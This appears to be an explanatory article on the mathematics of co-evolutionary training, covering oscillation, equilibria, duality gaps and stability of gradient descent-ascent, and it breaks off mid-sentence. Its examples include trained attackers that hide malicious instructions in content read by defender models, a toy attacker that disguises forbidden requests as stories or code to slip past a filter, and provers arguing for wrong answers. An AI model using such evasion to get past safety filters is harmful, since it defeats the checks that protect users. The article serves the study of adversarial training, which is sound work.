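# Oscillation and convergence when two learning systems train against each other

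## What changes when the opponent also learns

Co-evolutionary training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two or more learners train together, and each one's score depends on how the others currently behave. One learner may write attacks while another learns to resist them, or one may set problems while another learns to solve them. Developers like these methods because the training material gets harder as the learners improve, and nobody has to write it by hand. But training also becomes harder to predict, since scores may settle, swing within limits, or swing more and more widely.

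Ordinary training has a fixed target. A program that learns to label photographs trains on a set of correctly labelled ones, and a number called the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The program's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. That move is a gradient step, and a setting called the step size controls its length. Because the photographs stay the same, each short enough step lowers the loss further. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) starts from the basic result that under broad conditions this procedure ends at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss.

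The guarantee no longer holds when a second learner replaces the photographs. Each learner still takes steps that would improve its score if the other stayed fixed, but the other is changing too. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the two learners' gradients, joined into one vector, need not be the gradient of any single function. Training as a whole may then have no quantity that it reduces, and so no reason to converge. An engineer also has no single number for judging how the run is going.

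### Who trains against whom

Four pairings recur in this literature. In attacker–defender training, one model writes inputs meant to make another misbehave. For example, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an OpenAI model to hide malicious instructions in the emails and web pages that defender models read. In the second pairing, a problem-setter (also called a proposer, teacher or challenger) writes tasks for a solver, and an automatic checker marks the answers. In the third, a generator produces imitation data and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two to counterfeiters and police. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the fourth, in which a powerful prover argues for an answer, right or wrong, and a weaker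 verifier tries to work out what is true.

### Games, payoffs and updates

All of these can be described as games in the game-theory sense. A game is a set of players, each with a payoff that it is trained to raise. The payoff is a number that depends on the player's own behaviour and on everyone else's. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed. There are usually two players, but *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has three: one learner writes convincing proofs of the answer a solver gave, another writes convincing proofs of wrong answers, and a verifier is trained to tell the two kinds of proof apart.

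A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up attack and defence as a zero-sum game. A separate model rates each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the rating while the attacker tries to lower it.

Many real set-ups are deliberately not zero-sum. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the two sides have opposite payoffs on attacks, but the defender also trains on some harmless requests, which have their own reward. A defender that refused everything would beat every attack but do badly on the harmless requests.

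Problem-setting departs from zero-sum for a different reason. In the common scheme, described in *CompassPlay* (2026), the solver attempts a task several times, and the setter's reward is $1-s$, where the solve rate $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Harder tasks therefore earn the setter more, but the formula applies only when $s$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Without the lower cutoff, impossible tasks would earn the highest reward, so Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, give the setter nothing when every attempt fails. The solver then fails an impossible task without any matching gain for the setter.

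A best response is the behaviour that earns the highest payoff against a given, fixed opponent. Some methods jump straight to it each round. Gradient methods only take a short step towards a higher payoff, and with two learners somebody has to decide when each step happens. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two learners' parameters, $f(x,y)$ for a number that the first learner tries to lower and the second tries to raise, and $\eta$ for the step size. Under simultaneous updates both learners react to the same old state:

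$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t)$$

Under alternating updates the second learner waits and reacts to the first learner's new parameters:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \nabla_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t)$$

*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) compares simultaneous and alternating updates. The two rules differ by one subscript, which indicates whether the second player responds to the first player's old parameters or its newly updated ones, and this difference substantially affects convergence.

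Both simultaneous and alternating updates appear in work with language models, usually in coarser form. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues have a single model play both challenger and solver, and they update both roles at once by taking one step on the sum of the two losses. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) alternates in long phases. The setter trains for many steps against a frozen copy of the solver, and then the solver trains on the setter's tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) also alternates, training the verifier and then the prover in each round. The models' weights start afresh every round, but the data carries over, because the verifier trains on solutions from a mixture of earlier provers.

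The order in which the two systems update is separate from the order in which they move within a game. In *MAGIC* (2026), the defender sees the attacker's prompt before answering, and this order would be the same whichever of them trained first. The order of moves also affects which solutions a game has. The 2021 prover–verifier paper proved that its game has dysfunctional solutions when the prover commits first, and desirable ones when the verifier goes first or both move at once.

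### A swing in six rounds

Take an invented attacker with two disguises for a forbidden request. It can wrap the request in a story or in computer code. The filter it faces has limited attention to divide between the two: if it gives stories 80 percent, it catches 80 percent of the stories and 20 percent of the code. Let $p$ be the share of attacks that are stories and $q$ the share of the filter's attention that goes to stories. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through, is then

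$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

The attacker is trained to raise this number and the filter to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. With a step size of one half, the attacker's gradient step changes its story share by 50 minus the filter's share, in percentage points. The filter's step changes its own share by the attacker's share minus 50. In this example, the attacker starts at 80 percent stories, the filter starts at 50, and they take turns updating.

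| Round | Attacker's story share (%) | Success after attacker's step (%) | Filter's story share (%) | Success after filter's step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 32 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 68 | 50 | 50 |

In round 1 most attacks are stories, so the filter shifts towards stories and the success rate drops to 32 percent. The attacker then moves away from stories, and by round 3 it is sending mostly code to a filter still weighted towards stories, so 68 percent of attempts get through. The filter shifts back towards code, the attacker returns to stories, and after round 6 both are exactly where they began. Each step improved the learner's payoff against its opponent at that moment or left it unchanged, but neither learner gained anything over the six rounds.

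Freezing the filter removes the oscillation. With the filter's story share held at 80 percent, the attacker's success rate climbs from 32 to 50 to 68 to 80 percent and stays there, because by then every attack is code. Learning on a fixed task usually follows this pattern.

The oscillation gets worse when both systems update at the same time. By round 2, the same arithmetic would raise the filter's share to 110 percent, so it has to stop at 100. Every attempt succeeds after round 3, and none succeeds after round 5.

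### Training as a path

A dynamical system consists of a state, a rule that turns the present state into the next one, and the path that results from applying the rule repeatedly. Training fits this description. In the example, the state is the pair of story shares and the path is a loop of six points. For two language models, the state is both sets of parameters, plus anything else the rule uses, such as saved copies of earlier opponents. If $z_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $F$ is the rule, training is $z_{t+1} = F(z_t)$, with some randomness because the models sample their outputs.

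Depending on the game, the learners can follow nearly any path. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) cites a result that every continuous dynamical system arises as simultaneous gradient descent in some game. Any guarantee that the learners will settle must therefore come from the particular payoffs and update rule.

A score curve shows much less than the path because it reduces the whole state to one number. Eight of the twelve success rates in the table are 50 percent, though the learners are in different positions. An engineer who logged the score only at the end of rounds 2, 3, 5 and 6 would see a flat line while both learners were moving. The learners would stay put only at shares of 50 and 50, where neither could gain by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium). The path in the table circles that point without reaching it.

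### Four shapes of a score curve

**Settling** means that the swings die away and both learners stop changing. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their game can end this way if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and the generator's updates are small enough. The generator then matches the distribution of the real data exactly, and the discriminator gives every sample a probability of one half. The proof assumes that training adjusts the generator's output distribution directly. Real training adjusts network parameters, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the result, which relies on convexity (roughly, a bowl-shaped problem), does not carry over to that case.

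**Bounded oscillation.** The score keeps rising and falling within limits, as in the table. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar when they tracked their attacker's success rate against one defender during a large run. The rate dipped when the defender learned to resist the current line of attack, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. In their controlled experiments, the defender's robustness on held-out tests climbed fairly steadily during training, whereas the invented filter ended up where it started. You could not see this difference from the training score alone.

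In a **growing oscillation**, each swing is wider than the last. The textbook example is a game whose payoff is the product of the two players' choices, with no limit on either choice. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (Nan, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that simultaneous gradient steps in such games move away from the equilibrium, while alternating steps cycle around it. A success rate must stay between 0 and 100 percent, so its swings cannot keep growing. The result may look like a very large bounded oscillation, as it did for the filter under simultaneous updates.

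**Early plateau at a trivial solution.** The training curve flattens because the learners have found an easy way to satisfy their payoffs, which is easily mistaken for settling into something useful. In *PopuLoRA*, a baseline model that set and solved its own coding problems reached a near-perfect solve rate within 200 training steps by setting problems it could already solve. Solve rates oscillated when separate setters and solvers trained together. Some of Kuba and colleagues' zero-sum runs degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the solver began answering most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. They then added a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' payoffs, so the game was no longer zero-sum, and found that training could go on more or less indefinitely.

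### From fictitious play to language models

The subject is older than modern machine learning. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, presented dynamical systems whose steady states are the solutions of a game. In 1951 he published fictitious play, a method in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to all the opponent's past moves. Brown's players took turns, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, though later authors mostly had them update simultaneously. Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' accumulated records converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. There was hope that this held for games generally until 1964, when Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* presented a three-by-three game in which play circles the equilibrium without closing in on it. Generative adversarial networks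 brought the problem into deep learning in 2014. Many language models that train each other followed in 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 OpenAI was giving GPT-Red about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

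## Why mutual adaptation makes learners circle

The attacker and the filter in the six-round example circled their equilibrium without reaching it. A textbook game shows why. One learner sets $x$ to any real number and tries to lower the product $xy$, while the other sets $y$ to any real number and tries to raise it. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), where the product stays at zero if either learner changes its number alone.

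The six-round example is the same game written in different variables. Let $a$ and $b$ be the attacker's and the filter's story shares, each minus one half. The attacker's success rate is $\tfrac12 - 2ab$, so the attacker gains by lowering $ab$ and the filter by raising it.

### A circle in continuous time

Imagine first that both learners adjust without pause, each at a speed equal to its own gradient. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so

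$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium is $x^2+y^2$, and its rate of change is

$$2x\frac{dx}{dt} + 2y\frac{dy}{dt} = -2xy + 2xy = 0.$$

The distance from the origin never changes, so the pair moves on a circle. Starting at $(r, 0)$, it follows $x = r\cos t$, $y = r\sin t$ and completes a lap in $2\pi$ units of time. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) compare the constant quantity to the energy of a frictionless mechanical system.

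The product $xy$ swings between $-r^2/2$ and $r^2/2$ twice a lap. Its rate of change is $x^2 - y^2$. The first learner's movement contributes the $-y^2$, which always pushes the product down, and the second's contributes the $x^2$, which always pushes it up, so each undoes the other's progress. Over a full lap the product averages zero, the same as if both learners had stayed at the equilibrium.

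Each learner overshoots because the push on it depends on the other's position. When $x$ returns to zero, $y$ is farthest from zero, so $x$ is moving at its fastest and continues past zero. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, describe the same overshoot in a toy generative adversarial network with one parameter on each side. All the real data sit at zero, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator scores a point by multiplying it by a slope $\psi$. The generator's point reaches zero when the slope is steepest, so it continues past. The payoff in this network is a curved function of $\theta\psi$, but $\theta^2+\psi^2$ still stays constant.

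### Steps of finite size

Computers train in steps. Under simultaneous updates with step size $h$, the new values are $x_{t+1} = x_t - hy_t$ and $y_{t+1} = y_t + hx_t$. Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (x_t - hy_t)^2 + (y_t + hx_t)^2 = (1+h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2),$$

because the terms $-2hx_ty_t$ and $+2hx_ty_t$ cancel. The squared distance grows by the factor $1+h^2$ at every step, wherever the pair is. For $h = 0.1$ that is only 1 percent, but after 1,000 steps the distance itself has grown by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145-fold.

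Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain the drift geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. The continuous path bends around the circle, but each step follows the tangent and so lands outside it. Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. Covering the same training time in 10,000 steps of 0.01 still multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.65. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) point out in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that if the step size shrinks quickly enough during the run, the growth levels off, but the pair ends up on a larger circle instead of at the equilibrium.

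The attacker and the filter were taking steps of size 1 in the $xy$ game's units. Simultaneous updates of that size would double their squared distance from the equilibrium each round, which is why the filter's share exceeded 100 percent so early.

Under alternating updates the steps are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - hy_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + hx_{t+1}.$$

Move $x_t$ to the left of the first equation and multiply both sides by $x_{t+1}+x_t$. Do the same in the second equation with $y_t$ and $y_{t+1}+y_t$. The results are

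$$x_{t+1}^2 - x_t^2 = -hx_{t+1}y_t - hx_ty_t,$$
$$y_{t+1}^2 - y_t^2 = hx_{t+1}y_{t+1} + hx_{t+1}y_t.$$

Adding them cancels the mixed term $hx_{t+1}y_t$. What remains rearranges to

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 - hx_{t+1}y_{t+1} = x_t^2 + y_t^2 - hx_ty_t.$$

So the quantity $Q = x^2+y^2-hxy$ has the same value after every round. To see how far the pair can wander, write $r^2$ for $x^2+y^2$ and use the fact that $xy$ always lies between $-r^2/2$ and $r^2/2$:

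$$\left(1-\tfrac{h}{2}\right)r^2 \le Q \le \left(1+\tfrac{h}{2}\right)r^2.$$

When $h$ is below 2, both brackets are positive and $r$ stays between two fixed limits. The path lies on an ellipse, and its largest distance from the centre is at most $\sqrt{(1+h/2)/(1-h/2)}$ times its smallest. For $h = 0.1$ that factor is 1.051, so the ellipse is within about 5 percent of a circle, and a lap takes about 63 rounds. For $h = 1$ the ellipse is visibly stretched and each round advances the pair by exactly a sixth of a lap, which is why the attacker and the filter were back where they started after six rounds.

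The limit at 2 is sharp. Bailey and colleagues include $h=2$ in their condition, but the lower bracket is then zero, so the bound no longer restricts anything. Starting from (1, 0), steps of size 2 lead to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and further outwards, although $Q$ equals 1 throughout.

Bailey and colleagues prove that the result also holds when $x$ and $y$ are lists of numbers and the payoff is $x^\top My$ for any fixed matrix $M$. The two learners may use different step sizes, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Their paths stay bounded when $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$ is below 2 divided by the norm of $M$, which is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. The limit on the step sizes therefore depends on the most strongly coupled pair of directions.

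Alternating updates preserve the area of a cloud of starting points. When one learner moves alone, it slides the points sideways by different amounts, which changes the cloud's shape but not its area. An alternating round consists of two such slides, so the area stays constant. A simultaneous step of size $h$ in the $xy$ game multiplies the area by $1+h^2$. By a theorem of Poincaré, bounded paths and constant area together imply that, from almost every starting point, the learners return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often.

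Taking turns stops the players from drifting outward but doesn't move them toward the equilibrium. To converge, they need something more, such as damping, or the extragradient and optimistic updates that correct for where the opponent is heading. Bailey and colleagues' bound also assumes that nothing limits the players' choices. For games in which the players choose probabilities, *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that alternation helps plain gradient steps. The guarantee covers the players' average behaviour, not where they finish.

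### Descent and rotation

Most games mix circling with ordinary descent. Balduzzi and colleagues found a way to separate the two. Put both learners' parameters into one vector $z$, and let $\xi(z)$ hold each learner's gradient of its own loss. Continuous training then follows $dz/dt = -\xi(z)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$, which records how every gradient entry responds to a small change in every parameter. Like any square matrix, $J$ is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

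$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J+J^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(J-J^\top).$$

Place the equilibrium at $z = 0$. Close to it, $\xi(z)$ is approximately $Jz$, so the squared distance changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|z\|^2 = -z^\top Jz = -z^\top Sz.$$

The antisymmetric part $A$ drops out because $z^\top Az$ equals its own negative and so must be zero. At each instant, $S$ moves the learners inward or outward, and $A$ only rotates them.

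If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game has a potential: a single function that joint training descends, even though each learner looks only at its own loss. Such a run behaves like ordinary training. If $S$ is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics, and $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ stays constant along the path. The $xy$ game is of this kind, with

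$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In any zero-sum game, the effect of $y$ on the first learner's gradient is the negative of the effect of $x$ on the second's. $A$ therefore contains all the interaction between the learners, and $S$ contains only the curvature of each learner's loss in its own parameters.

However, opposed payoffs are neither necessary nor sufficient for circling, as two examples from Balduzzi and colleagues show. With losses $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$, the game is zero-sum, but the learners do not circle because neither one's gradient depends on the other's number. With losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$, the game is not zero-sum, but the learners circle the point $(a, b)$. Many training set-ups for language models are not zero-sum, and this alone does not prevent circling.

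In a Hamiltonian game where the learners' parameters follow closed paths, no function of those parameters can keep decreasing throughout training, because it returns to its starting value after each lap. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, make the equivalent point that descent on a single function rules out periodic orbits.

Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, notes that a function keeps falling despite rotation if the rotation runs along its level curves while the rest of the motion descends it. Suppose that $S$ pulls inwards equally in all directions, with one hundredth of the rotation's strength. The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by about 6 percent a lap, while the payoffs still swing through almost their whole range. Measuring that distance requires already knowing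 where the equilibrium is. If $S$ pulls inwards in some directions and pushes outwards in others, the distance need not fall.

Ran groups adversarial training with ordinary descent because a single function defines the game. That grouping doesn't seem to fit $xy$, where the function rises and falls twice per lap rather than steadily decreasing.

The split applies to the matrix $J$ at each point, but *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) warns that one cannot in general write a whole game as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. A training run may pass through some regions where descent dominates and others where rotation does.

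### Learners that are not bilinear

The $xy$ game is bilinear, meaning that with one number held fixed, the payoff is a straight-line function of the other. Neural networks don't have this property, but much of the rotation still carries over to them, though usually not in exact circles.

Near an equilibrium of a smooth game, the matrix $J$ gives a linear approximation of how the learners move. The real part of each eigenvalue of $J$ gives the strength of the inward pull, and the imaginary part gives the speed of turning. If every real part is positive and the steps are small enough, nearby learners spiral in, and the nonlinear terms that $J$ leaves out cannot reverse this. However, *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) identifies large imaginary parts as one of two major causes of failure under simultaneous updates, along with real parts of zero.

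*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence of this rotation in real networks. The researchers trained generators on handwritten digits, small photographs and simple synthetic data. They drew a straight line from the parameters early in training to those near the end, and measured the angle between this line and the joint gradient at points along it. Under pure attraction the gradient lies along the line, and under pure rotation it is perpendicular. They found significant rotation around the stable points in all three cases. These are small image models, so the result makes rotation in language-model training plausible but does not establish it.

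The closed orbits are much more fragile. When the real parts are exactly zero, $J$ cannot settle whether the learners converge, and the neglected terms decide. Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to the game, so that the payoff becomes

$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2 - \tfrac14y^4\right).$$

Half the squared distance from the centre now changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2-y^4)$. Averaged around a circle of radius $r$, this rate is $\varepsilon(r^2/2 - 3r^4/8)$, which is positive when $r^2$ is below $4/3$ and negative when it is above. Learners that start near the centre therefore drift out, those that start far away drift in, and both end up circling at a radius of about 1.15. However small $\varepsilon$ is, a single attracting cycle replaces the family of circles. Hsieh and colleagues cite a theorem that perfectly balanced systems like $xy$ "almost never" occur among smooth systems.

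The contrast between simultaneous and alternating updates weakens for the same reason. Hsieh and colleagues show that once a game has a proper attractor, both kinds of update converge to it from nearby with high probability, provided that the steps are small and shrink over time. With a fixed step size, the order of updates can still determine whether training converges. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) reports experiments on random games in which the players were trained with momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step into the next. In two of three games with 1,000 dimensions, alternating updates converged while simultaneous ones diverged.

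Far from an equilibrium, $J$ is no longer a guide, but circling can survive there too if the game behind the networks is simple. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study games in which each learner's parameters pass through a smooth function, such as a network, and only the outputs meet in a bilinear game. The attacker and the filter would be a case of this if a network produced each story share. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two output probabilities and $u^*$ and $v^*$ their equilibrium values. In continuous time the learners conserve

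$$\int_{u^*}^{u}\frac{s-u^*}{\|\nabla u\|^2}\,ds + \int_{v^*}^{v}\frac{s-v^*}{\|\nabla v\|^2}\,ds,$$

where each gradient measures how strongly the output responds to its own parameters at the output value $s$. If both gradients have length 1, this is half the squared distance again. The learners repeat the same loop for ever, provided that neither starts where its gradient vanishes and that each can reach its equilibrium output by following its gradient. Otherwise they may come to rest at a point that has nothing to do with the equilibrium.

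Training does converge in some other hidden games. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with alternating updates reach an equilibrium with high probability. Their theorem requires each learner's own loss to be strongly convex in the network's output, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. This curvature pulls the learners inward, which $xy$ does not do. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so the guarantee is hard to apply to large data sets.

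## Equilibria, and which of them training is drawn to

Learners that stop oscillating settle at a fixed point, a state that the training rule leaves unchanged. This point is not necessarily an equilibrium of the game, because equilibria depend only on the payoffs, while the point where learners settle also depends on their update rules and learning rates.

### Nash, local Nash and minimax points

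As before, one learner sets $x$ and tries to lower $f(x,y)$, while the other sets $y$ and tries to raise it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ for which every alternative $x$ and $y$ satisfies

$$f(x^*,y) \le f(x^*,y^*) \le f(x,y^*).$$

The left inequality means that the second learner cannot gain by changing alone, and the right inequality means the same for the first. In a local Nash equilibrium, the inequalities only need to hold for alternatives close to $x^*$ and $y^*$. Researchers settle for the local version because finding a true Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

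Some games have no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, even a local one. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example $f = \sin(x+y)$, where the first learner chooses $x$ to minimize $f$ and the second chooses $y$ to maximize it. Wherever both gradients vanish, $f$ is at a peak in both $x$ and $y$ or at a trough in both. The first learner can lower $f$ by moving away from a peak, and the second can raise it by moving away from a trough.

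Jin and colleagues also object that the Nash definition ignores who moves first. It treats the two sides as choosing at the same moment, but in adversarial training someone picks a classifier and an attacker then looks for noise that fools that particular classifier. The first mover should therefore judge each $x$ by what happens after the reply, which is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{y} f(x,y).$$

A global minimax point is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ in which $x^*$ minimises $\phi$ and $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$. Such a point exists if $f$ is continuous and $x$ and $y$ are chosen from closed, bounded sets.

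Jin and colleagues' local minimax point restricts both sides to small moves. The reply $y^*$ must be a local maximum of $f(x^*,y)$. Moving $x$ by up to a small distance $\delta$ must also fail to help the first learner once the second has replied, where the reply may move up to a distance $k(\delta)$:

$$f(x^*,y^*) \le \max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le k(\delta)} f(x,y').$$

The allowance $k(\delta)$ can be much larger than $\delta$, but it has to shrink to zero as $\delta$ does.

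When each learner has a single parameter, second derivatives are usually enough to tell the kinds apart. Write $f_{xx}$, $f_{yy}$ and $f_{xy}$ for them, and take a point where both gradients are zero. It is a local Nash equilibrium if

$$f_{xx} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f_{yy} < 0,$$

and a local minimax point if

$$f_{yy} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f_{xx} - \frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}} > 0.$$

The last expression is the curvature of $f$ along $x$ when $y$ keeps adjusting to its best reply. Since $f_{yy}$ is negative, this adjustment can only add to the curvature. A point can therefore fail the Nash test and pass the minimax test, but not the other way round. With many parameters, the same conditions apply to matrices, and "positive" means "positive in every direction". Points that pass these tests with strict inequalities are called strict.

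When the parameters are unconstrained, the fixed points of gradient updates are the points where both gradients vanish. In a smooth game, these include every local Nash equilibrium and every local minimax point, but not necessarily every global minimax point. Jin and colleagues give the example $f = 0.2xy - \cos y$. If $y$ must stay between −4 and 4, the first learner does best at $x = 0$, because any other $x$ lets the second learner make $f$ larger, and the best replies are $y = \pm\pi$. But at $(0,\pi)$ the slope in $x$ is $0.2\pi$, so the next gradient step moves $x$ away.

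Neural networks can also settle at points where an output no longer responds to small changes in the parameters. Flokas and colleagues proved that in some games the set of starting points from which gradient play ends at such points has positive volume, so a random start has a nonzero chance of leading there.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The duality gap of a zero-sum game measures how far a pair of learners is from a Nash equilibrium:

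$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y) = \max_{y'} f(x,y') - \min_{x'} f(x',y).$$

Adding and subtracting $f(x,y)$ splits the gap into the most the second learner could gain and the most the first learner could gain, each while its opponent stays fixed. Neither term can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when neither learner can gain by changing alone.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The attacker and the filter in the six-round example were playing this game, with stories and code in place of heads and tails.

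Suppose the attacker sends 80 percent stories and the filter gives stories 50 percent of its attention. The attack success rate is then 50 percent. The attacker cannot improve on that, because both disguises work equally well against an evenly divided filter. The filter could move all its attention to stories and cut the success rate to 20 percent. The gap is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, all of it due to the improvement available to the filter.

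In general, the gap in this game is

$$\left|p-\tfrac12\right| + \left|q-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two story shares. At the end of the six rounds it reads 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. It never gets near zero, even when the success rate is 50 percent, as it would be at equilibrium.

The gap is sometimes uninformative or impossible to compute exactly. In the $\sin(x+y)$ game it is 2 everywhere, because either learner can always reach its best possible score by changing only its own choice, so there is no Nash equilibrium, where the gap would be zero. In the $xy$ game with $x$ and $y$ unbounded, it is infinite everywhere except at the origin. For two language models, nobody can compute the maximum and minimum exactly, and training a new opponent gives only a lower bound on what a best response would gain.

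### The eigenvalue test

When both learners are slightly away from a fixed point, the training rule acts on their displacement almost as a matrix would. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks it. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the matrix turns the displacement as well as stretching or shrinking it.

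In continuous time, a displacement that belongs to the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the joint gradient $\xi$, changes in size as $e^{-\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)t}$. The fixed point is therefore stable if every eigenvalue has a positive real part. If any real part is negative, some displacements grow. (Jin and colleagues include the minus sign in their matrix, so their version of the test asks for negative real parts.)

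Training in simultaneous steps of size $h$ multiplies the same displacement by $1-h\lambda$ each time. The fixed point is stable if every one of these multipliers has absolute value below 1. Squaring $|1-h\lambda|$ turns this into a limit on the step size:

$$h < \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2} \quad\text{for every eigenvalue } \lambda \text{ of } J.$$

Rotation enlarges the denominator but not the numerator, so learners that circle quickly need much smaller steps. A multiplier of absolute value exactly 1 leaves stability undetermined, as does a real part of zero in continuous time.

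### Adding damping to the $xy$ game

The $xy$ game has no inward pull at all. Giving each learner a small cost for large values adds one:

$$f(x,y) = \frac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy - \frac{\mu}{2}y^2, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

The origin is the only Nash equilibrium. The gradients and their matrix are

$$\xi = \begin{pmatrix} \mu x + y \\ -x + \mu y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} \mu & 1 \\ -1 & \mu \end{pmatrix},$$

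and the eigenvalues of $J$ are $\mu \pm i$. In continuous time the learners therefore still complete a lap in $2\pi$ units of time, but their distance from the origin shrinks as $e^{-\mu t}$. With $\mu = 0.1$, it falls by about 47 percent a lap.

Under simultaneous steps, the squared distance is multiplied each time by

$$(1-h\mu)^2 + h^2 = 1 - 2h\mu + h^2(1+\mu^2).$$

This is below 1 only if

$$h < \frac{2\mu}{1+\mu^2}.$$

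For $\mu = 0.1$ the limit on the step size is about 0.198. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9925, so the learners spiral in and after 1,000 steps are at about 2.3 percent of their starting distance. With a step size of 0.3, each step multiplies it by 1.031, so they spiral out and after 100 steps are about 4.6 times as far away as at the start. The payoffs and the equilibrium are the same in both runs.

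The limit is so tight because the opponent is also learning. If $y$ were fixed, $x$ would be minimising a quadratic with curvature 0.1, and any step size below 20 would converge. When $y$ learns too, the limit is 101 times smaller. A step size tuned against a frozen opponent could therefore easily diverge when both sides train.

Alternating the updates restores most of the range of step sizes that converge. The same calculation now gives a limit of $2/(1+\mu)$, or about 1.82. At $h = 0.3$, the alternating learners spiral in by about 3 percent a round, while the simultaneous ones spiral out by about 1.5 percent. In the undamped game, alternation only kept the orbit from growing, but here it lets the damping shrink the orbit.

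The damping also makes the duality gap finite. The best responses are $y' = x/\mu$ and $x' = -y/\mu$, and substituting them gives

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(\mu + \tfrac1\mu\right)(x^2+y^2).$$

For $\mu = 0.1$, the gap is 5.05 times the squared distance from the origin, so it falls steadily when $h$ is 0.05, though the score $f$ swings up and down.

### An attractor that one learner would rather leave

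Now take

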